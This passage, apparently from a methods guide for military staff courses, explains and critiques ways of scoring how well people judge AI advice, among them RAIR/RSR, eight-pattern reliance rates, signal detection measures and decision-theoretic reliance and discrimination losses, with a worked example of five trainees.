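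A more accurate assistant makes RSR harder to measure. With the 95%-accurate assistant, the trainee was right and the assistant wrong in only two of the 100 cases, so RSR could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The hotel-review and disease studies dealt with this by showing far more wrong advice than the AI would normally give. Even then, each hotel-review participant probably had only about four cases for RAIR and four for RSR, which is enough for a group average but not for an individual grade. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* used 120 cases per person because only half of the possible patterns count.

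Adding wrong advice to a training exercise can make trainees too cautious later. If half the advice is wrong, they have good reason to accept less of it, and they may carry that caution over to an assistant that is nearly always right. An instructor who adds errors should at least tell trainees that the exercise contains more of them than normal use would.

Finally, RAIR and RSR do not count the eight cases where trainee and assistant share an error. If D had noticed and corrected five of those errors, D's final accuracy would have risen from 85% to 90%, but RAIR and RSR would not have changed. That would be a serious omission for a staff, because a commander needs officers who doubt a conclusion even when the assistant agrees with it.

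### Scoring all eight patterns

A research group in Milan has tried to bring back the cases where the first answer and the advice agree. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini write each of the eight patterns as three digits, for the first answer, the advice and the final decision, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues name every pattern in *Under what influence* (2026).

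| Pattern | Name | D's cases | E's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | beneficial reliance | 58 | 58 |
| 110 | detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | detrimental reliance | 8 | 8 |
| 001 | beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | beneficial over-reliance | 18 | 11 |
| 010 | detrimental self-reliance | 4 | 11 |
| 101 | beneficial self-reliance | 9 | 11 |
| 100 | detrimental over-reliance | 3 | 1 |

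This improves on the traditional names, which use "over-reliance" both for errors that the AI caused and for errors that it merely shared. But the new names can also confuse, because "over-reliance" now covers any switch to the AI's answer, including a switch to the right answer. For feedback, the counts are probably more useful than the names.

Both papers combine the patterns into a single rate called appropriate reliance. Patterns 011, 101 and 001 always count in the trainee's favour. Pattern 111 counts only if the trainee became more confident after seeing the advice, and 000 counts only if they became less confident. The rate includes confidence because advice can have an effect without changing the trainee's answer. Unlike RAIR and RSR, it can give some credit to a trainee who starts to doubt an error they share with the AI.

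But the rate fails the test of blanket trust. Most people would probably feel more confident when an assistant agrees with them. If a trainee's confidence rises at every agreement, all the 111 cases count and none of the 000 cases do. The rate then equals final accuracy, so A and E tie again at 80%.

The rate can also penalise people whose confidence is steady, such as experts who are already sure of a diagnosis and have little room to become surer. Campagner and colleagues applied it to four earlier studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI and decided again. Twelve radiologists read knee scans, 21 medical professionals read heart traces, 7 orthopaedists read spinal X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees watched endoscopy videos. The radiologists scored worst, at 0.28, although their final decision and the AI were both right in about 65% of their cases.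 Nearly all of those cases would have earned credit only if the radiologist's confidence had risen.

The published values also conflict. For the heart traces, Campagner and colleagues report a rate of 0.52, but Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17 for what appears to be the same study. The two papers may have treated the agreements differently. Until someone explains the gap, neither figure is a safe benchmark for a course.

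### Bias and influence in the medical studies

Campagner and colleagues also criticise RAIR and RSR directly. They object that each score uses only a fraction of the cases, which makes it less precise and harder to interpret, and they propose two odds ratios in their place. (They also describe Schemmer and colleagues' combined measure as a single value of 0 or 1, but it is a pair of scores.) The first ratio, automation bias, compares how often people accepted wrong advice with how often they rejected it:

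- Automation bias = [n100 / (N − n100)] / [n101 / (N − n101)]

Here n100 and n101 are the numbers of cases with those patterns, and N is the total number of cases. For D, the first ratio is (3/97)/(9/91), or 0.31. The second ratio, self-anchoring bias, compares 010 with 011 in the same way, so it is high when people reject correct advice. For D, it is 0.19. For both ratios, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response.

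These ratios carry almost the same information as RSR and RAIR. C has a value of 1 on both, since C accepted half of each kind of advice. (The paper says that automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 0, but by its own formula that happens when RSR is 0.5.) Any gain in precision is also doubtful, because D made only 12 decisions about wrong advice and dividing by 100 cases doesn't add more. Blanket distrust still gives a perfect score of 0 for automation bias, and blanket trust still gives the same score for self-anchoring bias.

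The ratios do show how differently clinicians responded. Self-anchoring bias was 6.94 among the radiologists, who rejected right advice far more often than they accepted it, and 0.20 among the orthopaedists, who usually accepted it. Cabitza and colleagues pooled these studies and found that clinicians who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 28% of the time. Their pooled bias figures, converted back to acceptance rates, imply that clinicians accepted roughly a third of the right advice and less than a fifth of the wrong advice. These rates are close to what Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets. They suggest that clinicians have some discrimination and a low acceptance tendency, much like E, though E is better at both kinds of case.

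The last new measure, the influence index, subtracts the first answer's agreement with the AI from the final decision's agreement with the AI, with both corrected for chance. It was highest for the X-rays, at 0.27, which Campagner and colleagues interpret as a sign that the AI substantially improved decisions there. The evidence is thin, since seven orthopaedists reading 12 images made only 84 final decisions. For the knee scans the index was 0.00 overall, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, where every subgroup of radiologists scored between 0.03 and 0.18.

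The bigger problem is that the index doesn't account for whether the advice was right. If the two routes in the worked example come up equally often, A scores 0.68, D 0.42, C 0.34, E 0.24 and B 0. These scores rank the trainees by how much advice they accepted, which puts C, who guesses, ahead of E. A companion measure, appropriate influence, does take correctness into account. It corrects the appropriate reliance rate for the value expected by chance, but that correction depends on how accurate the AI and the person are, and A and E are as accurate as each other both before and after the advice. If confidence rises at every agreement, they tie again.

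## Separating discrimination from the tendency to accept

RAIR and RSR each mix discrimination with acceptance tendency. Signal detection theory uses the same two rates to measure the two separately.

### Two overlapping curves and a cut-off

The theory describes people who must decide, on uncertain evidence, whether something is there. For example, a radar operator sees a faint blip and decides whether to report an aircraft. The aircraft is the signal, and anything else that produces a blip is noise. Reporting an aircraft that is there is a hit, and reporting one that isn't is a false alarm.

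*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check an AI's output for errors and unfairness. Berger and colleagues extend this approach to advice-taking. They treat correct AI advice as the signal, so accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. They count only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's, so in a two-answer task the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

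Suppose the assistant contradicts a trainee's choice of route. She looks at the map again, checks how old the last sighting is, and forms an impression of how likely the assistant is to be right. Her impressions vary from case to case, but if she has any skill, they are stronger, on average, when the assistant is right. On a graph, they form two overlapping bell curves, one for right advice and one for wrong. She accepts the advice whenever her impression is stronger than a cut-off called the criterion.

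Two formulas recover the picture from her decisions:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It is 0 for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative for someone who accepts advice readily and positive for someone reluctant to accept it.

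(An instructor who makes wrong advice the signal, as a course on catching errors might, will get the same d′ but a c with the opposite sign. A misprint causes more trouble. The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, has a minus sign between the two terms of c, which would make c equal to −d′/2 and tell the instructor nothing new.)

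Youden's J is simpler. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, with no bell curves involved.

| Trainee | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepts everything) | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | −1.89 | 0.00 |
| B (accepts nothing) | 0% | 0% | −0.25 | 1.89 | 0.00 |
| C (accepts half, at random) | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D (accepts often, with judgement) | 82% | 25% | 1.47 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
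| E (accepts seldom, with judgement) | 50% | 8% | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

J passes both tests and gives A, B and C exactly zero. Sensitivity very nearly passes both, and its small values for A and B come from a correction explained below. A no longer ties with E. The column for c shows how D and E differ in caution, which a single accuracy score could not show.

J and d′ part ways when a trainee changes how cautious she is. Suppose D's ability to judge advice stays the same, with a d′ of 1.47, and only her cut-off moves. The bell curves then give these rates:

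| c | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | 80% | 27% | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 55% | 9% | 0.46 |
| 1.50 | 22% | 1% | 0.21 |

J falls by more than half even though she judges advice as well as before, so grading on J encourages trainees to adopt a particular acceptance threshold as well as to judge advice well. Sensitivity stays constant, provided that the two bell curves describe her impressions fairly well.

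Both measures need the trainee's first answers. On a concurrent record, the trainee who never read the advice would get a d′ of 0.83 from map reading alone.

### The correction for rates of 0 and 1

The z of 100% is infinite, so d′ has no value for A or B unless someone adjusts the rates first. The usual remedy, which Bartlett and McCarley also use, is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. D's hit rate becomes 18.5/23 and her false-alarm rate 3.5/13, while E's rates become 11.5/23 and 1.5/13.

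The correction moves every rate toward 50%, and moves it further when there are fewer cases. A accepted all 22 pieces of right advice and all 12 pieces of wrong advice. After the correction, A's hit rate is 22.5/23, or 97.8%, and the false-alarm rate is 12.5/13, or 96.2%. This difference is entirely due to the unequal numbers of cases, and it gives A a d′ of 0.25. The same arithmetic gives B a d′ of −0.25.

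This error of a quarter of a point grows as the assistant becomes more accurate. When trainees disagreed with the 95%-accurate assistant described earlier, its advice was right 27 times and wrong twice. By accepting all of it, A would get a corrected d′ of 1.13, almost as high as the score E got through real judgement. Ranking trainees on d′ in that exercise would therefore reward A for copying the assistant.

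A simple fix is to make the additions proportional to the number of cases of each kind. Of the 34 disagreements, 22 are AI-right, so the instructor adds 22/34 to the hits and 12/34 to the false alarms, and twice those amounts to the totals. A and B then both get exactly zero, D stays at 1.47 and E rises to 1.25. Using equal numbers of AI-right and AI-wrong disagreements would also work, but nobody can arrange this in advance because which cases are disagreements depends on the trainee's first answers.

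Even with the right correction, d′ is unreliable when it comes from one trainee in one exercise. If E had accepted one more piece of wrong advice, E's d′ would have dropped from 1.20 to 0.87, so the gap between D and E could easily be due to chance.

### Adding confidence ratings

A decision to accept or override shows only which side of the cut-off an impression fell on. If trainees also rate how sure they are, the instructor can see more of the two curves. Suppose D rates the assistant's answer in each disagreement on a four-point scale, and accepts when the rating is one of the top two:

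| D's rating of the advice | AI right (22 cases) | AI wrong (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| surely right | 12 | 1 |
| probably right | 6 | 2 |
| probably wrong | 2 | 3 |
| surely wrong | 2 | 6 |

Each boundary between adjacent ratings is a possible cut-off, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. If D accepted only advice she was sure was right, her hit rate would be 55% and her false-alarm rate 8%. If she overrode only advice she was sure was wrong, the rates would be 91% and 50%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it summarises her discrimination across all the cut-offs.

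The area is also the chance that a trainee rated the AI's advice higher in a randomly chosen case where it was right than in one where it was wrong, with ties counting as half. The table has 264 such pairs, and D's ratings score 219 of them, so her area is 0.83. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong gets 0.5, and perfect ratings get 1. The area needs no correction for extreme rates and no assumption about bell curves.

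Its weakness is that it scores the ratings and ignores the decisions. A trainee could give the same ratings as D, accept the assistant's answer every time, and still get 0.83. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires a person both to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. The area measures only the first. It is useful for feedback, because a trainee with a high area and a J of zero has noticed the bad advice and needs to learn to override it. But if it were used to grade reliance decisions, a trainee who accepted every answer could get full marks.

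### When wrong advice is more varied than right advice

The formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Berger and colleagues make this assumption, as do Bartlett and McCarley. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate aren't enough to test the assumption.

There is some reason to doubt that the two curves are equally wide for AI advice. Wrong advice can be glaring, such as a route over a bridge that engineers blew up last week, or it can look as sound as right advice. Impressions of wrong advice might therefore vary more than impressions of right advice. If the curve for wrong advice were about one and a half times as wide, a single pair of curves would fit the corrected rates of both D and E. The two trainees would then be equally good at judging advice but use different cut-offs, and the whole difference between 1.47 and 1.20 would be due to E's caution.

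Ratings also help check whether it is reasonable to assume equal widths. D's table gives three cut-offs, whose d′ values without the correction are 1.50, 1.58 and 1.34, from strictest to loosest. These are close enough that equal widths seem reasonable for her, though 34 cases are too few to be sure. An instructor without ratings should be wary of comparing the d′ of two trainees whose values of c are far apart.

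### An instruction to stay sceptical

One obvious approach in a course is to tell trainees to be sceptical. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this on 131 people, 61 of them students in a laboratory and 70 recruited online. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated. Everyone sorted 216 images alone in the first session, then sorted the same images in a second session with scripted advice that the researchers presented as coming from an AI.

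The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks before returning to 90%. All participants heard that the AI was very good but could make errors. The sceptical group also heard that some errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition was useful for spotting the others. They were advised to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

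Peters and Scharlau used signal detection theory differently from Berger and colleagues. They treated the type of image as the signal, so their d′ measures how well people sorted images, with or without help. It averaged 0.95 in the first session and 1.83 in the second. To study reliance, they computed each person's change in d′ between sessions separately for right and wrong advice. Someone who relied well would gain from right advice and lose nothing from wrong advice.

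They estimated these values with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that each person's d′ varies around a group average. The model estimates the individual values and the average together, rather than computing each person's d′ separately from raw rates. It gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, and the range is wider where there are fewer decisions. This matters because wrong advice was much rarer than right advice.

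The sceptical instruction probably reduced the benefit of good advice a little, and there is no clear sign that it protected people from bad advice. This is a weaker finding than the one in the paper's abstract, which reports that the instruction made performance worse. Overall, d′ rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, and the plausible ranges overlap heavily. When the advice was right, the sceptical group gained 0.13 less, and the range for that difference excludes zero. When the advice was wrong, it lost 0.07 less, but that range includes zero. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the four sub-experiments.

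The paper also counts how often people switched to advice that contradicted their first-session answer, so its data can be rescored with "the AI is right" as the signal:

| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical instruction | 74.4% | 34.3% | 1.06 | −0.12 |
| Neutral instruction | 74.0% | 34.8% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The groups are practically identical on both numbers, so the instruction made people neither more reluctant to accept advice nor better at judging it. Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning might work better if it stayed on the screen, because a continuous disclaimer reduced over-reliance in an earlier study.

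These d′ values probably overstate how well participants told good advice from bad. Their first answers came from a separate session at least a day earlier, so they would have changed some answers even without advice. The counts imply that when the AI repeated a person's earlier error, the person still gave the right answer about a third of the time. They were sorting the image again, and sometimes did it better. A course should collect the first answer just before the advice appears.

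Trust followed the same pattern as in the hotel-review experiment. People who reported more trust gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). Participants' trust fell while the AI was doing badly and did not recover when the AI improved, yet afterwards they sorted images with its help as well as they had before.

### Comparing people with simple rules

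When the signal is the state of the world, d′ no longer measures reliance. Anyone who copies every answer gets the AI's own d′, which may be high. Bartlett and McCarley addressed this by comparing people's performance with that of several rules for combining a person's judgement with an aid's.

In three experiments, with 40, 37 and 36 people recruited from an Australian university, participants decided whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was only 52 to 48. In half the trials, an aid showed its answer before the image appeared. The aid had a d′ of 3, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time. In the first and third experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, and in the third, participants earned points for correct answers.

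The aid raised people's d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 from a starting level of about 2. The table shows how far the d′ predicted by five of the seven rules exceeded the d′ people achieved.

| Rule for combining the two judgements | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| weigh both sets of evidence by how reliable they are | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| move one's own cut-off by the ideal amount after each verdict | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
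| leave every decision to the better of the two | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| in a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time, at random | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| settle each disagreement by tossing a coin | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

People did better than a coin toss and about as well as someone who follows the aid on a random 93% of images. They got about 90% of the images right, which is fewer than if they had always followed the aid. Showing them the strength of the evidence made no detectable difference, although using it well would have helped a great deal.

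Bartlett and McCarley also looked at how far participants' cut-offs for calling an image orange moved after each verdict. The shifts were much smaller than the random 93% rule predicts, so participants were not following that rule. They leaned toward the aid, but not nearly enough for an aid that good. Several strategies can produce the same d′, so an instructor who wants to know which one a trainee is using needs the criterion as well.

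The closest evidence to a military setting is a 2009 study of a combat identification system, which helps soldiers tell friend from foe. Bartlett and McCarley cite this study, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, as one of three in which people also moved their cut-offs in the right direction after an aid's advice, but by less than the ideal amount. A soldier deciding whether a figure is hostile has a far quicker and narrower task than a staff officer predicting a route, so the finding may not apply to staff work.

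### Is the problem poor judgement or too little acceptance?

Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with what they call a hybrid confirmation tree, and used d′ and c to explain the result. In the tree, a person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. They simulated the tree by pairing people who had answered the same cases unaided. It was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and about 4.5 points overall.

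Their abstract attributes the gap to people's inability to tell correct advice from incorrect. The paper itself adds a second reason, which is that people accept too little advice. The average rates for disagreements suggest that the second reason matters more:

| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
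| the person who received the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| an independent second person | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

The second person is barely better at separating right AI answers from wrong ones, but differs greatly in c, the tendency to accept. In 100 typical cases, there were 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in 21 and wrong in 13. The people who received advice settled about 17.5 of the 34 correctly, compared with about 21 for the second person. If the advice-takers had kept their poor d′ of 0.43 but sided with the AI as readily as the second person did, they would have settled 20.7 correctly, almost as many as the second person. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given 21 correct. These figures are rough, because a d′ computed from average rates can differ from the average d′. In four of the datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so Berger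 and colleagues had to infer acceptance by comparing groups.

The two numbers are most useful for showing how the balance differs between tasks. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people only 51%, and people would have matched the tree just by accepting the AI's advice more often. In the book-review dataset, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%. Their criterion was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped. A class like the first needs to learn about the AI's track record, while a class like the second needs practice at spotting its errors.

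Explanations of the AI's answers had no consistent effect on d′ or c across 16 sets of conditions with more than 50,000 decisions. The people who were best at the task unaided also did not differ systematically from the worst on either measure. Skill at the task and skill at judging advice may be largely separate, which would be a good reason for a staff course to score skill at judging advice directly.

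### Costs and the right amount of caution

Two alarm systems can be equally sensitive but have very different consequences, because one misses more events and the other raises more false alarms. In a 2014 experiment reported in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton gave each of 60 students one of four alarm systems, all with a d′ of 2.32. The system that raised alarms most readily caught 91% of events and gave false alarms on 15% of non-events. The one that raised them least readily caught 67% and gave false alarms on 3%. With 100 events and 100 non-events, the first would miss 9 events and raise 15 false alarms, and the second would miss 33 and raise 3.

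The students responded to about 97% of the alarms whichever system they had, so those with systems that raised alarms more readily responded more often. Zuniga and colleagues think this was because checking a false alarm had almost no negative consequences. Trainees in an exercise without stated consequences have just as little reason to adjust their caution.

Once the costs are known, signal detection theory gives the best criterion for a trainee's level of discrimination. If accepting wrong advice costs k times as much as overriding right advice, and the two curves are equally wide, the expected loss is lowest when

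- c = ln(k × AI-wrong disagreements / AI-right disagreements) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal costs, the best c for D is ln(12/22)/1.47, or −0.41. Her actual c is −0.12, so she should accept slightly more advice. With k = 4 the best value is 0.53, and she should accept a good deal less. The formula also explains a result in Berger and colleagues' model, that people should lean toward accepting when the AI is more accurate than they are. In that case most disagreements are ones where the AI is right, so with equal costs the logarithm is negative.

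A trainee's c therefore can't be judged good or bad until the instructor has decided how serious each kind of error is and set the mix of cases. D's d′ is higher than E's (1.47 against 1.20) however the errors are weighted, but at k = 4 E's level of caution is about right and D's is not.

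## Losses measured against an ideal decision-maker

Sensitivity and the criterion are measured in standard deviations, so a commander can't tell from them how many decisions went wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, also separates how often people accept advice from how well they choose when to accept it, but measures both as lost payoff. It compares each person with an imagined decision-maker who makes perfect use of the available evidence.

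The framework addresses a puzzle in earlier studies. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they accept too little advice. Yet some of the same studies trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they accept too much. C fits both descriptions, because C's 75% lies between the trainee's 70% and the assistant's 80%, and C accepted half of the wrong advice. Telling C to accept more or less advice would not fix the main problem, which is that C chooses at random.

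### Building the benchmark

The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the trainee's first answer and the AI's advice, and must choose one of the two answers. She knows how often each is right given the evidence, but she doesn't know the answer to the case in front of her. In the example, a correct decision earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, so the payoff over 100 cases equals final accuracy. Guo and colleagues then define four quantities:

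- Reliance level = the share of disagreements in which a person accepts the AI's answer
- Rational baseline = the payoff from always accepting or never accepting, whichever is higher
- Rational benchmark = the payoff of the ideal decision-maker, who weighs the evidence in each case
- Mis-reliant benchmark = the best payoff she could get if she had to accept advice as often as the trainee did

Always accepting the advice gives the baseline of 80. The ideal decision-maker follows the cue, which gives the benchmark of 88. She has the 58 shared right answers, gets 19 more by accepting the advice in the 20 disagreements where the cue is favourable, and gets 11 by overriding it in the other 14. Her reliance level is 20/34, or 59%, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate level. The gap of 8 between baseline and benchmark is the most that using the evidence can add, and it is the unit for the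 losses.

For the mis-reliant benchmark, she ranks the disagreements by how likely the AI is to be right and accepts from the top until she has accepted as many as the trainee did. E accepted 12, so she accepts 12 from the favourable group, and on average 11.4 of these are right. She overrides the rest, which adds 0.4 correct decisions from the favourable group and 11 from the other. With the 58 shared right answers, the total is 80.8.

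The two losses follow:

- Reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / 8
- Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − the trainee's actual score) / 8

| Trainee | Reliance level | Mis-reliant benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepts everything) | 100% | 80.0 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B (accepts nothing) | 0% | 70.0 | 70 | 2.25 | 0.00 |
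| C (accepts half, at random) | 50% | 85.3 | 75 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| D (accepts often, with judgement) | 62% | 87.4 | 85 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| E (accepts seldom, with judgement) | 35% | 80.8 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Guo and colleagues measure reliance loss as lost payoff because distance from the appropriate reliance level can be misleading. If the AI and the person were both guessing, every reliance level would earn about the same, and none would deserve criticism. In the example, accepting one piece of advice too many loses about 0.6 of a correct decision, while accepting one too few loses 0.9. D accepted one too many and lost very little, while E accepted eight too few and lost about seven correct decisions.

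The payoffs can also penalise one kind of error more than the other. Suppose the penalty for accepting wrong advice is four times the penalty for overriding right advice. The ideal decision-maker still accepts the advice when the cue is favourable, because the advice is then 95% likely to be right, which is above the 80% threshold. But never accepting is now better than always accepting, so B's reliance loss falls to 1.00 and A's rises to 2.73. E's reliance loss falls from 0.90 to 0.40, and E's total loss is now slightly below D's.

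### Why neither loss works alone

A and B have a discrimination loss of zero, which is a perfect score. This happens whenever a trainee accepts all of the advice or none of it, because an ideal decision-maker who had to accept the same number of pieces would make the same decisions. Reliance loss depends only on how many pieces of advice a trainee accepts, so a trainee who accepted a random 20 of the 34 would have a reliance loss of zero without any skill.

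Adding the two losses doesn't help, because the sum is just the distance between final accuracy and 88, divided by 8, and A and E tie again at 1.00. Their separate losses are also similar, at 1.00 and 0.00 for A and 0.90 and 0.10 for E. But A accepts too much advice and E too little, so an instructor needs to report the reliance level, which shows this difference, with the two losses.

Discrimination loss also depends on how much a trainee could lose at their reliance level. Someone choosing at random would have a discrimination loss of 1.41 at D's reliance level but only 0.91 at E's. After adjusting for this difference, E still does slightly better than D, although D has the higher d′. The two measures can rank trainees differently because the framework measures how close a trainee came to the best use of this particular cue, whereas d′ is calculated by assuming two bell curves.

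### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, all of which paired crowd workers with AI systems that are now several years old. The results show where people lost payoff with those systems, but may not hold for current ones.

The clearest result comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people 20 law school admission questions with four possible answers each. The AI got 65% right, and unaided people got 67% in a pilot. Some people saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw written explanations, with about 100 people in each condition. Every group with AI advice did better on average than either unaided people or the AI alone. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues concluded that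 explanations made people accept more advice whether or not it was right.

Guo and colleagues agree that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but find that this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it came from accepting answers in the wrong cases. A course based on the original conclusion might try to lower trust in the AI, whereas the reanalysis suggests people needed help recognising which answers to doubt.

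The size of that discrimination loss is less certain. Everyone answered the same 20 questions, and the AI's answer to each was fixed. If the ideal decision-maker can tell the questions apart, as the paper's definition of the task implies, it can learn from the pooled data exactly where the AI was wrong. Some of the loss would then come from errors that no participant could have spotted. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a less detailed description of the evidence and report that discrimination loss was still the main source of loss.

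Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Bansal and colleagues list the accuracies in one condition as 51.1% for unaided people, 87.0% for the AI and 74.6% for people who saw the AI's advice. In all five conditions that showed the AI's verdict, people would have done better by always accepting it. Even the ideal decision-maker gained little from having people's own answers, so Guo and colleagues consider the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can outperform the AI alone.

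Guo and colleagues also compared telling people the AI's accuracy with showing them a heatmap of influential words, each as support for the AI's verdict. People told the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss, while reliance loss was similar. The researchers think the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was the better judge. That is possible, since someone who knows that the AI is usually right may override it only when very sure. But the figure is the same for every review, so it can't show which verdicts are wrong. The people given the figure also accepted the most advice, which leaves less room for discrimination loss.

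In the third experiment (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and another made its own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues report a lower reliance loss for those who predicted first, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. In their appendix, which uses the less detailed picture of the evidence, they report the opposite for reliance loss, yet state that all the conclusions held. This result is therefore weak support for the sequential protocol.

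Guo and colleagues also conclude that people did better when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no, but the payoff rule makes that comparison unfair. Someone who said 50% for every defendant would score 0.75, while someone answering yes or no would have to be right 75% of the time to match that.

### What makes reliance appropriate

Researchers haven't agreed on a correct acceptance rate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several tests for excessive reliance. In one, people rely too much if they accept advice more often than the AI is right. D fails this test despite having the best final accuracy, because D's final decisions match the advice in 87% of cases and the assistant is right in 80%. In another, people rely too much if they accept wrong advice more often than right advice. Even A passes this test, because A accepts both equally often.

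The deeper disagreement is about whether to judge a decision by its result. Schemmer and colleagues do, an approach that Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability*. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which judges the decision by whether accepting the advice had the better expected result. Guo and colleagues present their framework as a precise version of this standard.

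The two standards conflict in the one disagreement where the cue was favourable but the assistant was wrong. A trainee had good reason to think the advice was 95% likely to be right. Under the outcome standard, accepting the advice was over-reliance and overriding it was appropriate, whereas under the strategy standard, accepting it was appropriate and overriding it was under-reliance.

The strategy standard is better for feedback on a single case. If an instructor told the trainee she was wrong to accept, she might learn to override advice whenever the cue is favourable. She would then get 1 of the 20 cases of that kind right instead of 19.

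But Guo and colleagues' losses don't fully follow the strategy standard, because they use the trainee's actual score. Suppose a trainee follows the cue in every case but that one, where she overrides the advice on a hunch. She gets 89 cases right, one more than the ideal decision-maker, and her discrimination loss is −0.24. Such luck averages out over many cases but can matter in a short exercise. To remove the effect of luck, an instructor could give 0.95 points for accepting and 0.05 for overriding in every case with a favourable cue, whatever the correct answer.

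The outcome standard's main advantage is that it needs only an answer key, not an estimate of how likely the advice was to be right. Schemmer and colleagues concede that a perfect RAIR and RSR will probably remain a theoretical goal, because nobody can detect random errors. In the example, even the ideal decision-maker has a RAIR of 0.86 and an RSR of 0.92, so D's RAIR of 0.82 is close to the best that the evidence allows. An instructor using these scores could also show trainees the ideal decision-maker's scores.

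Fok and Weld raise another objection with an example of two people who sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but both can tell exactly when it is right. With its help they reach 82% and 55% accuracy, yet both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance. This is a problem for anyone who wants one measure of overall performance, but it matters less in a course that scores skill at the task separately.

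The strategy standard is also difficult to apply because the scorer must decide what the trainee should have known. Fok and Weld list several possible reasons to expect the AI to do better, including its past record, the details of the case and the answer it gives. If trainees know only that the assistant is right in 22 of 34 disagreements, they should accept all its advice, and A's strategy is the best available. If they also know what the cue means, the same strategy has a reliance loss of 1.00.

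*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can't call people's decisions worse or biased if the scoring uses information the participants never received. An instructor should therefore explain the payoffs, the AI's record and what the cue means before marking trainees against the benchmark. The paper adds that using a rational benchmark doesn't mean expecting people to be perfectly rational.

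### What an instructor needs

The method needs a first answer from every trainee, because the reliance level covers only cases where that answer differs from the AI's advice. In Bansal and colleagues' study, a separate group gave the unaided answers, so the reanalysis had to use those answers to estimate what the advised people would have said. This substitution, like Berger and colleagues' group comparisons, can describe a group but cannot be used to grade an individual trainee.

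The method also needs a lot of data. Guo and colleagues explain it with an imagined group of 200 people who each decide 20 cases, which gives 4,000 decisions. For a single trainee, one answer can change the losses a great deal. If E had accepted one more piece of wrong advice, E's discrimination loss would have risen from 0.10 to 0.34.

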